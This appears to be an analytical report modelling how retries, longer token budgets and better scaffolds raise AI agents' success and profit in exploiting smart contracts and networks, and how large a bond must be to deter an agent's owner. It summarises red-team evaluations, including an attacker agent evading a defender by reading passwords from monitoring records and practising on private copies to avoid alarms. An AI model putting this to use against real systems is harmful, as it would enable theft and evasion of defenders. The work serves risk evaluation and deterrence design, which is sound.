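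These findings are compatible because retries help an agent that solves a task only some of the time, while longer attempts help one that runs out of tokens. Newer models are more reliable on short tasks, so retries add less there. Newer models can also make progress on long tasks that older models can't solve however long the attempt runs.

Suppose half of a group of contracts take 5 million tokens each to exploit and the other half take 30 million. An older model succeeds in 20% of attempts on the first half and never on the second. A newer model succeeds in 90% of attempts on the first half and, given enough tokens, 60% on the second.

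| Use of compute per contract | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt of 5 million tokens | 10% | 45% |
| Ten attempts of 5 million tokens | 45% | 50% |
| One attempt of 50 million tokens | 10% | 75% |
| Ten attempts of 50 million tokens | 45% | nearly 100% |

Nine more short attempts add 35 percentage points for the older model but only five for the newer one. Making a single attempt ten times as long adds nothing for the older model and 30 points for the newer one. These two options, shown in the middle rows, use the same token budget, so an attacker does better to use it for ten short attempts with the older model and one long attempt with the newer one.

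Retries still help the newer model once each attempt is long enough. Ten long attempts raise its success from 75% to nearly 100%. An evaluator who tried only short retries would see success level off at 50% and might wrongly conclude that retries no longer help this model.

### Why the gains don't multiply

As with HPTSA, multiplying the separate gains on InterCode would count some successes twice. Ten plain attempts solved 1.39 times as many puzzles as one, and ten attempts with prompt refinement solved 1.40 times as many. Multiplying the original 58% success rate by both factors gives 113%, which is impossible.

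Multiplying the separate gains can also underestimate their combined effect. In the example with two kinds of contract, short retries multiply the newer model's success rate by 1.11, and a longer single attempt multiplies it by 1.67. Applying both factors gives a predicted success rate of 83%, but ten long attempts reach nearly 100%. Retries help with the harder contracts only when each attempt has enough tokens, so the test with short attempts doesn't show that benefit.

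The options also draw on the same compute budget, so an attacker who spends compute on self-training has less left for attempts, and those attempts may vary less. After ten passes through the training examples, the Qwen agent kept repeating itself until it ran out of rounds on twice as many puzzles as before (1.8, up from 0.9).

An attacker can search for the combination of attempts, rounds, workflow and model with the highest success for a given total cost, so a sound estimate has to measure them together. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least raise the number of attempts and rounds until success stops improving, and show that it has stopped. This still wouldn't measure how success changes when an attacker also uses a better workflow or a stronger model.

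### Can more compute replace a stronger model?

A cheaper model can sometimes make up for a lower success rate with more attempts. If the weaker model succeeds with chance p₁ per attempt and the stronger one with chance p₂, the number of attempts the weaker model needs to match a single attempt by the stronger one is

k = ln(1 − p₂) / ln(1 − p₁)

If p₁ is 5% and p₂ is 60%, the weaker model needs about 18 attempts to match one attempt by the stronger model. The weaker model is therefore the better choice if each of its attempts costs less than an eighteenth as much. Brown and colleagues found a similar result in software repair, where 250 attempts by an open model beat the best single-attempt system. Replacing one strong attempt with many weaker ones requires a verifier, a target that the attacker can reset and a p₁ above zero.

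More compute doesn't help a weaker model once it has stopped improving, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on "The Last Ones". The two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on FrontierMath also levelled off earlier than later ones, which generally kept improving as their budgets grew. On the capture-the-flag puzzles, older models didn't catch up with newer ones even at 50 million tokens. Ranking the ten models by success at that budget gives almost the same order as ranking them by release date (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order).

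That correlation compares models at the same budget, so it doesn't show whether an older model with 50 million tokens could match a newer one with 5 million. Release date is an imperfect measure of training compute, because newer models may also have better data and training methods. A newer model isn't always better either, since release date had almost no relationship with success on HealthBench at the largest budget.

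The question also matters for laws that regulate models by the compute used to train them. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes a proposed international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs (arithmetic operations). Ord warns that a rapid increase in the compute used to run models could undermine rules based on training compute. If running a model for longer could fully replace training, an attacker could use a smaller, permitted model and spend more on each target. Cyber test results suggest that this could work for exploits within the smaller model's abilities, but not for harder ones.

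Self-training makes that limit less certain, because an attacker can use successful attempts to improve the model. The experiment with 33 training examples is too small to show how much a model could improve this way. Ord considers a wide range of possible effects of using inference compute in training, including a form of repeated self-improvement.

Someone setting a bond therefore can't assume that a test of one model with a very large budget also covers stronger models. The contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardened network illustrates this.

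## What changes when the target is live?

In most of the tests so far, a failed attempt used up only compute, because the evaluator reset the target and the agent started again. A live system may lock the account the agent was using, record the agent's actions or alert someone who repairs the flaw. Another attacker may take the money first. How much an attacker still gains from more attempts and larger budgets depends mainly on whether they can practise on an accurate private copy of the target.

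### When failures count

Wei and colleagues call a target stateful if an agent's actions affect how the target behaves later and nobody can undo them. Their examples are a login page that locks an account after several failures and a website that blocks an attacker's address after a suspicious request. A program file on the attacker's own computer is non-stateful, and so is any system the attacker has many identical copies of.

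Wei and colleagues' limit of one attempt is a simplification, because real targets often tolerate a few failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p, and after each failure the defender shuts the attacker out for good with chance *h*. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with chance

p / (p + (1 − p) × h)

| Chance of a shutout after each failure (h) | Agent with p = 2% | Agent with p = 60% |
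|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 51% | 99% |
| 10% | 17% | 94% |
| 50% | 4% | 75% |
| 100% (one attempt) | 2% | 60% |

On a target that the attacker can reset, the weaker agent succeeds 64% of the time within 50 attempts. A 10% risk of a shutout limits it to 17%, however many attempts the attacker can afford. The stronger agent loses only six percentage points. Defences that react to failures therefore do most harm to attackers who rely on retries, and least to those with a better model or a better-prepared agent. (A recorded failure may also become evidence for taking the agent's bond.)

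The formula assumes that p and h stay the same, but the effects of failed attempts can accumulate. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes this happening on a network of eight machines protected by Microsoft's Defender XDR, a commercial product that automatically detects and responds to attacks. The researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which sells an automated attack tool, and they ran that tool repeatedly to evaluate AI agents that configure the defences. In early trials, alerts from previous runs built up until Defender rated the machines as high-risk. It then isolated machines and restricted accounts so quickly that several attacks in a row produced almost no results.

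The researchers had to clear the alerts and reset the risk ratings after each experiment, which an outside attacker couldn't do. They don't report how many runs it took to trigger the response, so we can't estimate h from their experience.

Wei and colleagues point out that statefulness also limits an agent's ability to correct mistakes within a single attempt, because the agent can't return to an earlier state after a bad move. A larger token budget may therefore help less on a live system than in a test, even if the defender never notices the agent.

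### Practising on a private copy

A smart contract on the real ledger is stateful, but its code and the ledger are public, so an attacker can practice on a copy. The savings-club thief can make hundreds of failed withdrawals there without any member knowing, then run only the working exploit against the real contract.

Balances and prices on the live chain change after the copy is made, so an exploit that worked on yesterday's copy may fail today, although the attacker can make a fresh copy just before the theft. The agent may also have more money on the copy than a thief has, as in SCONE-bench. Gervais and Zhou gave A1 100,000 ether, whereas a real attacker might need a flash loan, which is a loan taken out and repaid within a single transaction. A1 handles only contracts with published source code. An attacker can copy and run a contract without the source code, but an agent has a harder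 time working out what the contract does.

An attacker usually can't see the code, data or alarm rules of a remote service such as a bank's payment system. Wei and colleagues note that the attacker can gather information about the system and build an imitation of it for practice. An AI agent can fail on the imitation any number of times, but what it learns is only useful if the imitation resembles the real system.

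Many systems fall in between. A company may run an open-source program that anyone can download, but with its own settings, data and monitoring. An attacker can develop an exploit on their own installation and then try it once on the company's. With *t* for the chance that an exploit which works on the copy also works on the live system, the chance of success is

t × q × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

Suppose the program is certainly exploitable, p is 2% and t is 70%. Ten practice attempts give the attacker a 13% chance of success on the live system, and 114 give 63%. More practice can never raise the chance above 70%, because every exploit developed on the copy has the same risk of failing on something the copy lacked.

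Controls outside the published code are one reason t can be below one. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine UK government organisations used AI models to look for flaws in their own public code. They recorded 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were critical and previously unknown, but other controls already protected against some of the rest. One agent lowered its rating of a flaw after learning that a backup mechanism was in place. An outsider who sees only the code might miss such a control and waste a live attempt.

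### How long the attacker has

Practising takes time, and someone else may find the flaw in the meantime. Gervais and Zhou estimated how often A1 would have finished before the original theft. For each past attack, they replayed a working exploit against earlier states of the ledger to find when the contract first became vulnerable. The time from then until the theft is the *attack window*. They could measure it for 19 of their 36 cases.

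A Monte Carlo simulation then estimated A1's chance of winning the race by drawing many random examples. Each of the 100,000 draws per model paired one of A1's running times with one attack window. A1 won if its running time fit within what was left of the window after any delay before it started.

The paper's summary gives a success probability of 86–89% if A1 starts as soon as the flaw appears, and 6–21% if it starts a week later. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because the first is the chance of finishing in time, whether or not A1 finds an exploit, while the second appears to include the chance of finding one. For OpenAI's o3-pro, multiplying the 85.9% chance of finishing in time by its 54.2% success rate gives 46.5%, the figure the paper lists for o3-pro with no delay. Dividing the figures for later starts by the same success rate isolates the effect of the delay.

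| Delay before o3-pro starts | Finishes in time | Finishes in time with a working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 46.5% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 45.3% |
| 6 hours | 70% | 38.1% |
| 12 hours | 55% | 30.0% |
| 1 day | 50% | 27.0% |
| 7 days | 39% | 21.0% |

Across all six models, the comparable fall is from 14–47% to 6–21%, so a week's delay cuts the chance of success by a little more than half. That is much less than the summary suggests. The paper also says that half of the windows lasted longer than 24 days, which can't be right if only 39% were still open after a week, but 24 hours would fit.

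The simulation models a finder racing a historical attacker who didn't have A1. Gervais and Zhou assume that only defenders have the tool, and they warn that past windows would no longer apply if attackers had it too. A defender who finishes in time would still have to get the contract paused or repaired, but the simulation leaves out that step, as well as rival thieves with similar agents. In a separate model where both sides have equal tools, they assume that each wins half the time.

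The published margins of error, about 0.2 percentage points, reflect only the number of random draws, which all reuse the same few windows. The paper's percentages seem to come from 18 windows, so 39% would be seven of them, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 61%. The sample also leaves out flaws that someone repaired before a theft and flaws that nobody has found yet.

Even so, the windows show that an attacker can benefit from more compute while still losing out from delay. An o3-pro run took 34 minutes on average, so ten runs one after another would take nearly six hours. That delay cuts the chance of finishing in time from 86% to about 70%. Running all ten in parallel would take only as long as the slowest run, but this doesn't shorten a single long attempt. A 15-hour run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardened network, would have finished in time in only about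 half of these cases.

### Tests with some defences

For remote systems, the main doubt is whether agents that succeed in a test would get past people and software trying to stop them. AISI's ranges in April 2026 had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

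AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, fills part of that gap. Its machines had automated protection, and both Astra models still completed the attack. But according to Help Net Security, nobody monitored the network or responded to the intrusion, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. The network also had no real users and none of the cloud identity services that most organisations rely on. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team.

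*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) added such opposition by having AI agents defend the network while others attacked it. Claude Opus 4.6 was always the attacker, and in the results below it was also the defender.

| Simulated network | Attacker's result without a defender | Attacker's result with a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one hour | 6 of 6 flags | 4 flags if the defender protected one machine, 0 if all |
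| 30 machines, one hour | 20 of 30 flags | 18–21 flags if the defender protected one machine, 0 if all |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines in 4.2 hours | 6 of 13 machines in 12.2 hours |
| Two linked organisations | 16 machines in about 48 hours over five sessions | 0 machines in 6.9 hours |

On the last network, the defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the remaining six hours trying to get round the block and gained nothing, so a larger token budget no longer helped.

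On the company network, the attacker took three times as long but still gained control of the central system that manages user accounts. The defender had changed the passwords but kept the monitoring system's original login details, and the attacker found the new passwords in that system's records.

These results probably overstate what defenders can do. The defenders in the two larger exercises had full access to every machine and a 30-minute head start. On the 30-machine network, they stopped the attack completely by making every server unreachable, which would presumably have stopped ordinary users too. The comparison for the two organisations is also uneven, because the attacker took only three machines in 4.2 hours in the first undefended session. When a smaller model defended that network, many of its measures missed the attack, but the attacker still took nothing in 4.7 hours, apparently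 because the strong passwords and other protections already in place were enough.

The same smaller model made no difference on the company network, where it locked itself out and the attacker took 11 machines as before. We therefore learn little about h from knowing only that a defender is present. The researchers report one run for each combination of network and defender, and some of them work for companies that sell security agents and cyber ranges.

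Real defences also miss many attacks. Prinos and Brush cite a test of eleven commercial security products against four simulated attack campaigns, in which most products neither blocked nor recorded most of the attacks. They also cite a four-year study of security teams that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01% came from real attacks. A team that gets so many false alarms may not act on an alert about a real attack.

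AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives evidence about alerts on a real platform. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to attack a staging copy of their own research platform. The copy held no real data but had the same defences as the live platform. Agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data or obtain login credentials. One model found a previously unknown five-step attack route for under £150 in tokens.

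A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of its aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to assume other credentials. AISI doesn't say what share of the activity this was, or whether an alert would have come early enough for someone to stop the attack. The study also started inside the platform, so it doesn't show how easily an outsider could get in.

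AISI's staff also had a copy of the whole system, including its alarms, which an outside attacker would rarely have. With one, an attacker could learn which actions go unnoticed before trying them on the real platform. When the models only read the source code, they reported many flaws that engineers judged less serious or impossible to exploit. Running the attack on the copy gave more conclusive results.

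*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, offers limited evidence about defenders, despite being recent. It tested Claude Code on capture-the-flag puzzles from an earlier RAND experiment with people. Those participants had up to eight hours and AI chatbots from August 2025, but almost never solved the harder puzzles. Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions and intervened mainly when a process got stuck.

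The study didn't test active defenders or alerts. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future evaluations include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, and note that AI may be helping defenders as well. They also observed that, because the target kept its state between attempts, one model continued from the progress a different model had left there, which saved time and money. A failed attempt can therefore make the next one easier if nobody removes what it left behind.

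### Which gains carry over

| Attacker's choice | Smart contract with public code and state | Private system built on open-source software | Remote service with hidden code and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Full gain on the copy, until someone repairs the flaw or takes the money | Full gain on the copied part, limited by t | Little gain if failures lead to a shutout |
| Longer attempts | Full gain, at the risk of finishing too late | Gain in preparation, uncertain on the live system | Uncertain, because the agent can't undo mistakes and defenders have longer to react |
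| Better tools and teams | Full gain | Gain in preparation, limited by t | Better planning should help, but a team that makes more tries may raise more alarms |
| Training and workflow changes beforehand | Full gain | Gain if the practice systems are similar | Gain if the practice systems are similar |

The evidence is strongest for smart contracts, because evaluators test agents on the same kind of copy an attacker would use. Someone setting a bond for an agent that could rob a public contract should therefore assume the agent's owner can make many long attempts unobserved. The main uncertainty is how quickly somebody else will find the flaw.

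An attacker who doesn't mind which organisation they rob can make up for lost retries on remote services by trying other targets. An agent with a 2% chance of breaking into each organisation would succeed at two out of 100 on average, with only one attempt at each. The espionage group that used Claude Code likewise broke into only a few of its many targets.

None of these studies varied the number of attempts or the token budget against the same defended network, or measured how often a failed attempt leads a defender to shut the attacker out. Without that figure, a benchmark result is very little help in predicting whether a persistent attacker would succeed against a remote service. If an agent succeeds in 2% of attempts, its eventual chance of success could be anywhere from 2%, if the first failure ends the attack, to nearly 100%, if the defender never reacts.

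## How does compute change the attacker's expected profit?

An attacker who can practise on a private copy pays for each attempt and chooses when to stop. The expected profit therefore depends on that choice, which depends on how much the exploit is worth.

### A target known to be exploitable

Suppose the attacker knows that the savings club's contract has a flaw the agent can exploit. Each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with chance *p*, and a working exploit is worth *V* after the costs of cashing out. The attacker makes up to *k* attempts and stops at the first success.

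The second attempt takes place only if the first fails, the third only if the first two fail, and so on. Adding up these chances gives an average of (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p attempts. The chance of success is pass@k, so

expected profit = (1 − (1 − p)^k) × (V − c/p)

The number of attempts, k, appears only in the first factor, which rises with k. If V is greater than c/p, each extra attempt raises the expected profit, so the attacker should continue until one works. Past failures don't change this, because that money is already spent and the next attempt still succeeds with probability p. The attacker should never start if V is less than c/p, because every attempt then loses money on average.

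If each attempt has a 4% chance of success (p) and costs $10 (c), an attacker needs 25 attempts on average to succeed, at an average total cost of $250. An attacker who keeps trying until one works would make an average profit of $9,750 from an exploit worth $10,000.

### A target that may be sound

An attacker rarely knows in advance that a contract is exploitable. If it isn't, the rule above would have the attacker spend money forever. Let q again be the chance that this agent can exploit the contract at all. After n failures, the attacker's estimate of that chance falls to

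qₙ = q(1 − p)^n / (q(1 − p)^n + 1 − q)

The next attempt brings in qₙ × p × V on average. The attacker should make it if that is more than c, and otherwise stop. An attacker who plans up to k attempts can expect

expected profit = q × (1 − (1 − p)^k) × (V − c/p) − (1 − q) × k × c

The last term is the cost of making all k attempts on a contract that was never exploitable.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose q is 50%, p is 4% and c is $10.

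| Value of the exploit | Most attempts worth making | Chance of success | Average spending | Expected profit from one attempt | Expected profit from the full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 27 | 33% | $218 | $10 | $115 |
| $10,000 | 90 | 49% | $572 | $190 | about $4,300 |
| $100,000 | 147 | almost 50% | $860 | $1,990 | about $49,000 |

The agent and the contract's code are the same in every row. The chance of success rises with the prize because a larger prize pays for a longer search. Each tenfold increase in the prize makes about 60 more attempts worthwhile. The attacker doesn't try for a prize below $500, although an attacker who knew the contract was exploitable would try for anything above $250.

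A test with one attempt per contract would measure a 2% success rate for this agent. Multiplying that by a $10,000 prize gives $200, less than a twentieth of what the full search earns.

The attacker doesn't need to know q and p precisely. With a $10,000 prize, stopping after 150 attempts instead of 90 reduces the expected profit by only about $190, while stopping after 30 reduces it by about $1,000. When the prize is large compared with the cost of an attempt, a sensible attacker who is unsure of q and p will err toward searching too long.

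The attacker's initial doubt matters more. If q is 10% instead of 50%, the attacker gives up on the $10,000 prize after 36 failed attempts and expects to make about $430. If q is 1%, the first attempt isn't worth its cost.

### When looking one attempt ahead is enough

The stopping rule considers only the next attempt. According to the chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, such a rule is optimal if, once the next step isn't worth taking, no later step will be either, whatever happens in between. Independent attempts on one contract meet this condition because each failure lowers the attacker's estimated chance of success. The same holds if the attacker is unsure of p, because repeated failure also suggests that p is low.

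The chapter's basic proof covers searches with a fixed maximum length, and searches without one need a further argument. Ross (1968) gave such an argument in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, for a searcher looking for an object hidden in one of several boxes. He showed that limiting the searcher to n searches reduces the expected profit very little if n is large, because the prize is finite and every search costs something.

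The simple rule can also fail when there are several boxes. In one of Ross's examples, the object is worth $100 (in dollars for convenience) and each search costs $50. There is a 40% chance that the object is in the first box, where a search always finds it. Otherwise it is in the second, where each search has a 65% chance of finding it. Searching either box once and then stopping loses money on average, and no plan limited to two searches makes an expected profit. But searching the first box once and then, if needed, the second up to twice earns about $2 on average, because not finding the object in the first box proves that it is in the second.

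An attacker who is sure that a contract contains one flaw, but doesn't know where, is in a similar position. If the attacker doesn't find it in the withdrawal rule, the other functions become more likely to contain it. Ross proved that when the prize is the same wherever the object is, the searcher should either stop or search the box with the highest chance of success per dollar. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* adds a place that no search can reach, which corresponds to a contract the agent can't exploit. Under a condition on the penalty for giving up, the searcher can then find the best stopping rule by planning as many searches ahead as there are places to look.

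An attacker who looks only one step ahead can also stop too soon if the agent learns from its failures, as A1 did with o3-pro. If the attacker considered only the first turn, they might not start a search that would have been profitable.

### What one success costs

The ratio c/p is the average cost of a success when the attacker can keep trying. Erol, El and colleagues call it the cost-of-pass in *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) and treat it as infinite if the model can't solve the problem. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes the same measure for cyber tests and calls it expected cost per success. An evaluator estimates it by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number that succeeded.

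Irregular gives results for an unnamed leading model on two of its challenges. On one about the misuse of encryption, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On the other, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Many criminals could afford these sums, even though both success rates look low.

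Most of the money went to failed runs. Successful runs cost only $2.87 and $7.15 on average because the agent stopped when it reached its goal, while many failed runs continued to the limit. Reporting only the cost of successful runs would make the second exploit look more than 100 times cheaper than it was.

These estimates can be very uncertain when successes are rare. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, but one success in 24 would produce a rate of about 4.16%. If that was the result, a 95% confidence interval for the cost per success would run from about $200 to $5,400.

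Even a test with no successes can be used to estimate a minimum cost per success. If n independent runs all fail, p is probably below about 3/n, so the cost per success is probably at least a third of what the evaluator spent. That minimum is about $3,300 after $10,000 of failed runs, but only 67 cents after $2. Irregular therefore recommends that evaluators report how much they spent before giving up on a challenge. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) similarly argues that success under a generous budget is an incomplete measure, because every reasoning step and tool call uses up some of that budget.

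### How long each attempt should be

The cost per success depends on how much the attacker lets the agent spend on each attempt. With a very small budget, almost every run ends too early, so the cost per success is very high. As the budget grows, more runs succeed and the cost per success falls. Eventually this cost rises again, because the extra tokens go mainly to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or can't solve the problem. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult challenges.

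An attacker who can retry wants the budget at the bottom of this curve, but an attacker with only one chance should choose a different budget. Another invented example shows this for a target that is certainly exploitable and an exploit worth $10,000.

| Spending on each attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success | Expected profit from one attempt | Expected profit from retrying until success |
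|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 4% | $250 | $390 | $9,750 |
| $30 | 15% | $200 | $1,470 | $9,800 |
| $100 | 25% | $400 | $2,400 | $9,600 |

An attacker who can retry does best with $30 attempts, whatever the prize, as long as it is worth pursuing, because V − c/p is highest where c/p is lowest. An attacker with only one chance does best with a $100 attempt here, but $30 would be better if the exploit were worth $500. A larger prize therefore justifies a longer attempt when there is only one chance. In a July 2026 review of ways to measure AI ability, METR describes the general version, in which the best level of spending maximizes the value of the result minus its cost.

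With retries, the three budgets give nearly the same profit, so an attacker after a large prize loses little by choosing the wrong one. But a budget too small for the exploit earns nothing, however often the attacker retries. A cost-per-success curve averaged over many tasks can hide this, because cheap successes on easy tasks may put its lowest point at a budget too small for harder ones.

### Better tools and cheaper attempts

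Irregular notes that an attacker who invests in tools beforehand may pay less for each attack than a test suggests. Whether the investment is profitable depends on the number of targets and how much the tools add to the profit from each.

If the attacker in the first example spends $20,000 on a better scaffold that doubles p from 4% to 8%, the expected profit per target rises from about $4,300 to $4,600 with a $10,000 prize. The gain is small because the attacker was already willing to make 90 attempts and would usually have found an exploit if there was one. The attacker recovers the cost of the scaffold after about 65 targets. If the scaffold also lets the agent exploit 60% of contracts instead of 50%, the expected profit rises to about $5,650, and 15 targets are enough. An attacker who can retry cheaply therefore gains more from an agent that can exploit more contracts than from one that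 needs fewer attempts.

Cheaper attempts raise expected profit by a larger percentage when the prize is small. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 66–70% over four generations of Claude models, and they estimate that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money as six months earlier. If the cost of an attempt in the first example fell by a factor of 3.4, the expected profit on a $1,000 contract would almost triple, from $115 to $335. On a $10,000 contract, it would rise by only about 10%. The smallest prize worth trying for would fall from $500 to about $150, so contracts holding amounts between those two figures would become worth attacking.

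### Effort also changes the prize

The model has treated V as fixed, but the amount an attacker takes also depends on how thoroughly it exploits a flaw. On the SCONE-bench problem FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from the same vulnerability, though a success rate counts each result as one success. Opus 4.5 drained every pool of money the flaw affected, while a less thorough agent might stop after one.

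This comparison is between two models, so it doesn't show how much more either would have taken with a larger budget. But an attacker with a working exploit can keep the agent running to look for other places where it works. Under the same stopping rule, the attacker continues as long as the extra money the agent is likely to find exceeds the cost of the extra compute.

Most of the money in the totals comes from a few contracts. The best results of Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 add up to $4.6 million on the contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million from its 20 contracts, nearly all of it from one, FPC. If it had taken only as much from FPC as GPT-5 did, its total would have been about $1.3 million, with the same 65% success rate. Over the full benchmark, the ten models together took $550.1 million in simulation.

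Huang and colleagues found a similar mismatch with newer models. On their 200 cases, Codex captured almost the same average share of the original attackers' profit with GPT-5.4 (43.3%) as with GPT-5.5 (43.7%), but it took $25.3 million with GPT-5.4 and $57.4 million with GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a lower average share (36.6%) but took $44.7 million, more than GPT-5.4. The original thefts in the whole benchmark had a median profit of $49,000, a mean of $2.1 million and a maximum of $513 million. An agent's total therefore depends heavily on whether it succeeds in a few very large cases.

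GPT-5.5 cost $2.39 per case, or about $480 for all 200. That is a tiny fraction of $57.4 million, but it excludes the cost of finding vulnerable contracts.

An exploit's difficulty is a poor predictor of its value. Xiao and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.10 to −0.02) between the complexity of 48 contracts attacked in 2025 and the money lost. They conclude that revenue depends mainly on how much money the contract holds when it is attacked. An estimate of V for a particular contract should therefore start with its balance and any other funds the same flaw might expose, and allow for both to change.

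### One attempt on each of 2,849 contracts

Xiao and colleagues estimated profit as well as revenue by scanning 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. They chose these from 9.4 million launched on one blockchain between April and October 2025, keeping only contracts with published code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available for trade. GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and its two exploits brought in $3,694 in simulation, for a profit of $218.

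That is a profit of $218 before other costs. METR recommends counting everything spent on a result as well as the cost of running the model, and here even a few hours of a skilled person's time would turn the profit into a loss. But the attacker could have spent less by filtering out more unpromising contracts first. Timing also mattered, because one of the exploits earned about $2,500 in October but could have earned nearly $19,000 at the contract's peak in June.

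The scan found only two exploits, which is too few to tell whether this kind of search is profitable on average. A 95% confidence interval for the expected number of exploits runs from about 0.2 to 7. At the average revenue of $1,847 per exploit, the expected revenue could be from about $450 to $13,000, against a cost of $3,476.

We also can't tell from the scan how many attempts would have been most profitable, because the researchers made only one per contract. A second pass over every contract would have cost about as much as the first, but could only have earned money from flaws the first had missed. If the first pass had exactly average luck and prizes stayed the same, the second would have been profitable only if p was below about 6%, which would mean that at least 30 or so contracts were exploitable and the first pass missed nearly all of them. If p was higher, the attacker would have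 done better to move on to new contracts.

Gervais and Zhou worked out how valuable exploits must be for this kind of search to pay. In their model, a fraction ρ of contracts is exploitable, each scan costs $3 and the attacker has a 50% chance of getting there before a defender with the same tool. The expected profit per scan is

ρ × V / 2 − c

The attacker breaks even when V is 2c/ρ, which is $6,000 if one contract in 1,000 is exploitable. A defender who earns 10% of V for reporting the flaw breaks even when V is $60,000.

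The formula assumes that a scan always finds the flaw if there is one. With o3-pro's measured success rate of 54.2% per run, the attacker's break-even value would be about $11,000. The $3 cost also looks low, since o3-pro's runs cost $3.59 on average. But the 54.2% comes from contracts that attackers had already exploited, and the rate could be quite different on new ones.

Gervais and Zhou compare the search to fishing, because an attacker may pay for hundreds of scans before finding an exploit. One exploit worth $100,000 pays for about 33,000 more scans. That money doesn't raise the expected profit of the next scan, but it helps the attacker keep going through a run of failed scans. Even if one contract in 1,000 is exploitable and the agent never misses a flaw, 3,000 scans have a 5% chance of finding nothing.

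An attacker can make more attempts on the contracts that would yield more. At the success rate in Xiao and colleagues' scan, one $1.22 attempt pays only if the contract would yield more than about $1,740. If it would yield $100,000, the first attempt is worth about $70, and the attacker can fail many times before another attempt is worth less than $1.22. If p is 20% on exploitable contracts, the attacker should make up to 19 attempts, costing at most about $23, and would find 99% of the flaws the agent can find. This may overstate the profit from high-value contracts, because their owners have more reason to pay experts to find the flaws first.

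## How large must a bond be to deter an attack?

A bond deters a theft if the attacker expects to lose at least as much as the theft would bring in. If the bond is *D* dollars and the attacker has a probability *δ* of being caught and forfeiting it, the expected loss is *δD*. The expected gain depends on when the attacker first puts the bond at risk. An attacker who practises on a private copy doesn't risk the bond until the theft itself, while one who can only try on the live system risks it from the first attempt.

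The two situations lead to very different conditions. Both follow from the profit model for an attacker who can retry, and neither comes from a published paper.

### If the attacker can search in private

An attacker with a working exploit has already paid for the search and can't get that money back. Using the exploit brings in V and costs δD on average, so the attacker will hold back only if

δD ≥ V

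This condition does not depend on p or q, because the attacker has already succeeded. For an exploit worth $10,000, the bond must be at least $12,500 if δ is 80% and $100,000 if δ is 10%.

A slightly smaller bond can keep the search from starting. To an attacker who would lose δD on average by using it, a working exploit is worth only V − δD. The first attempt finds one with chance q × p and costs c, so it isn't worth making if qp × (V − δD) is at most c. The bond that deters the search is therefore

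D ≥ (V − c/(qp)) / δ

If the first attempt isn't worth making, later attempts aren't either. For example, if an exploit is worth $10,000, q is 50%, p is 4% and each attempt costs $10, then c/(qp) is $500, so the bond must be at least $9,500/δ to deter the attack.

Relying on that $500 reduction would be risky. An agent hired to check the contract for flaws may find one at its client's expense, and a thief may buy an exploit from someone else. Neither has to pay for a search, so only a bond of V/δ deters them.

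*Too Late to Slash* (2026) describes a similar weakness in blockchains that require a bond from the operators of validators, the computers that approve transactions. An operator who wants to spend the same money twice needs other operators to join in. The usual argument for slashing, which means taking the bond, assumes that the operator can find out who would join only by signing two conflicting records, and that the signatures are evidence against the operator. If operators can instead find partners without signing anything, there is nothing to punish until the group is ready to attack. A private search for an exploit likewise gives nobody grounds to take the bond until the theft.

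### If every attempt risks the bond

An attacker who can't practise risks the bond with every attempt. One attempt brings in qpV on average, costs c and loses δD on average, so it isn't worth making if

D ≥ (qpV − c) / δ

With the same numbers, the bond only has to be $190/δ, a fiftieth of the amount needed against a private search. This assumes an agent that forfeits its bond also loses access to the target.

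It also assumes that a failed attempt is as likely to cost the bond as a successful one. In practice, people notice missing money more easily than a failed attempt. If δₛ is the chance of losing the bond after a success and δ_f the chance after a failure, the condition becomes

D ≥ (qpV − c) / (qp × δₛ + (1 − qp) × δ_f)

| Chance of losing the bond after a failed attempt | Bond needed if the chance after a theft is 80% |
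|---|---|
| 0% | $11,875 |
| 1% | about $7,360 |
| 10% | about $1,670 |
| 80% | about $240 |

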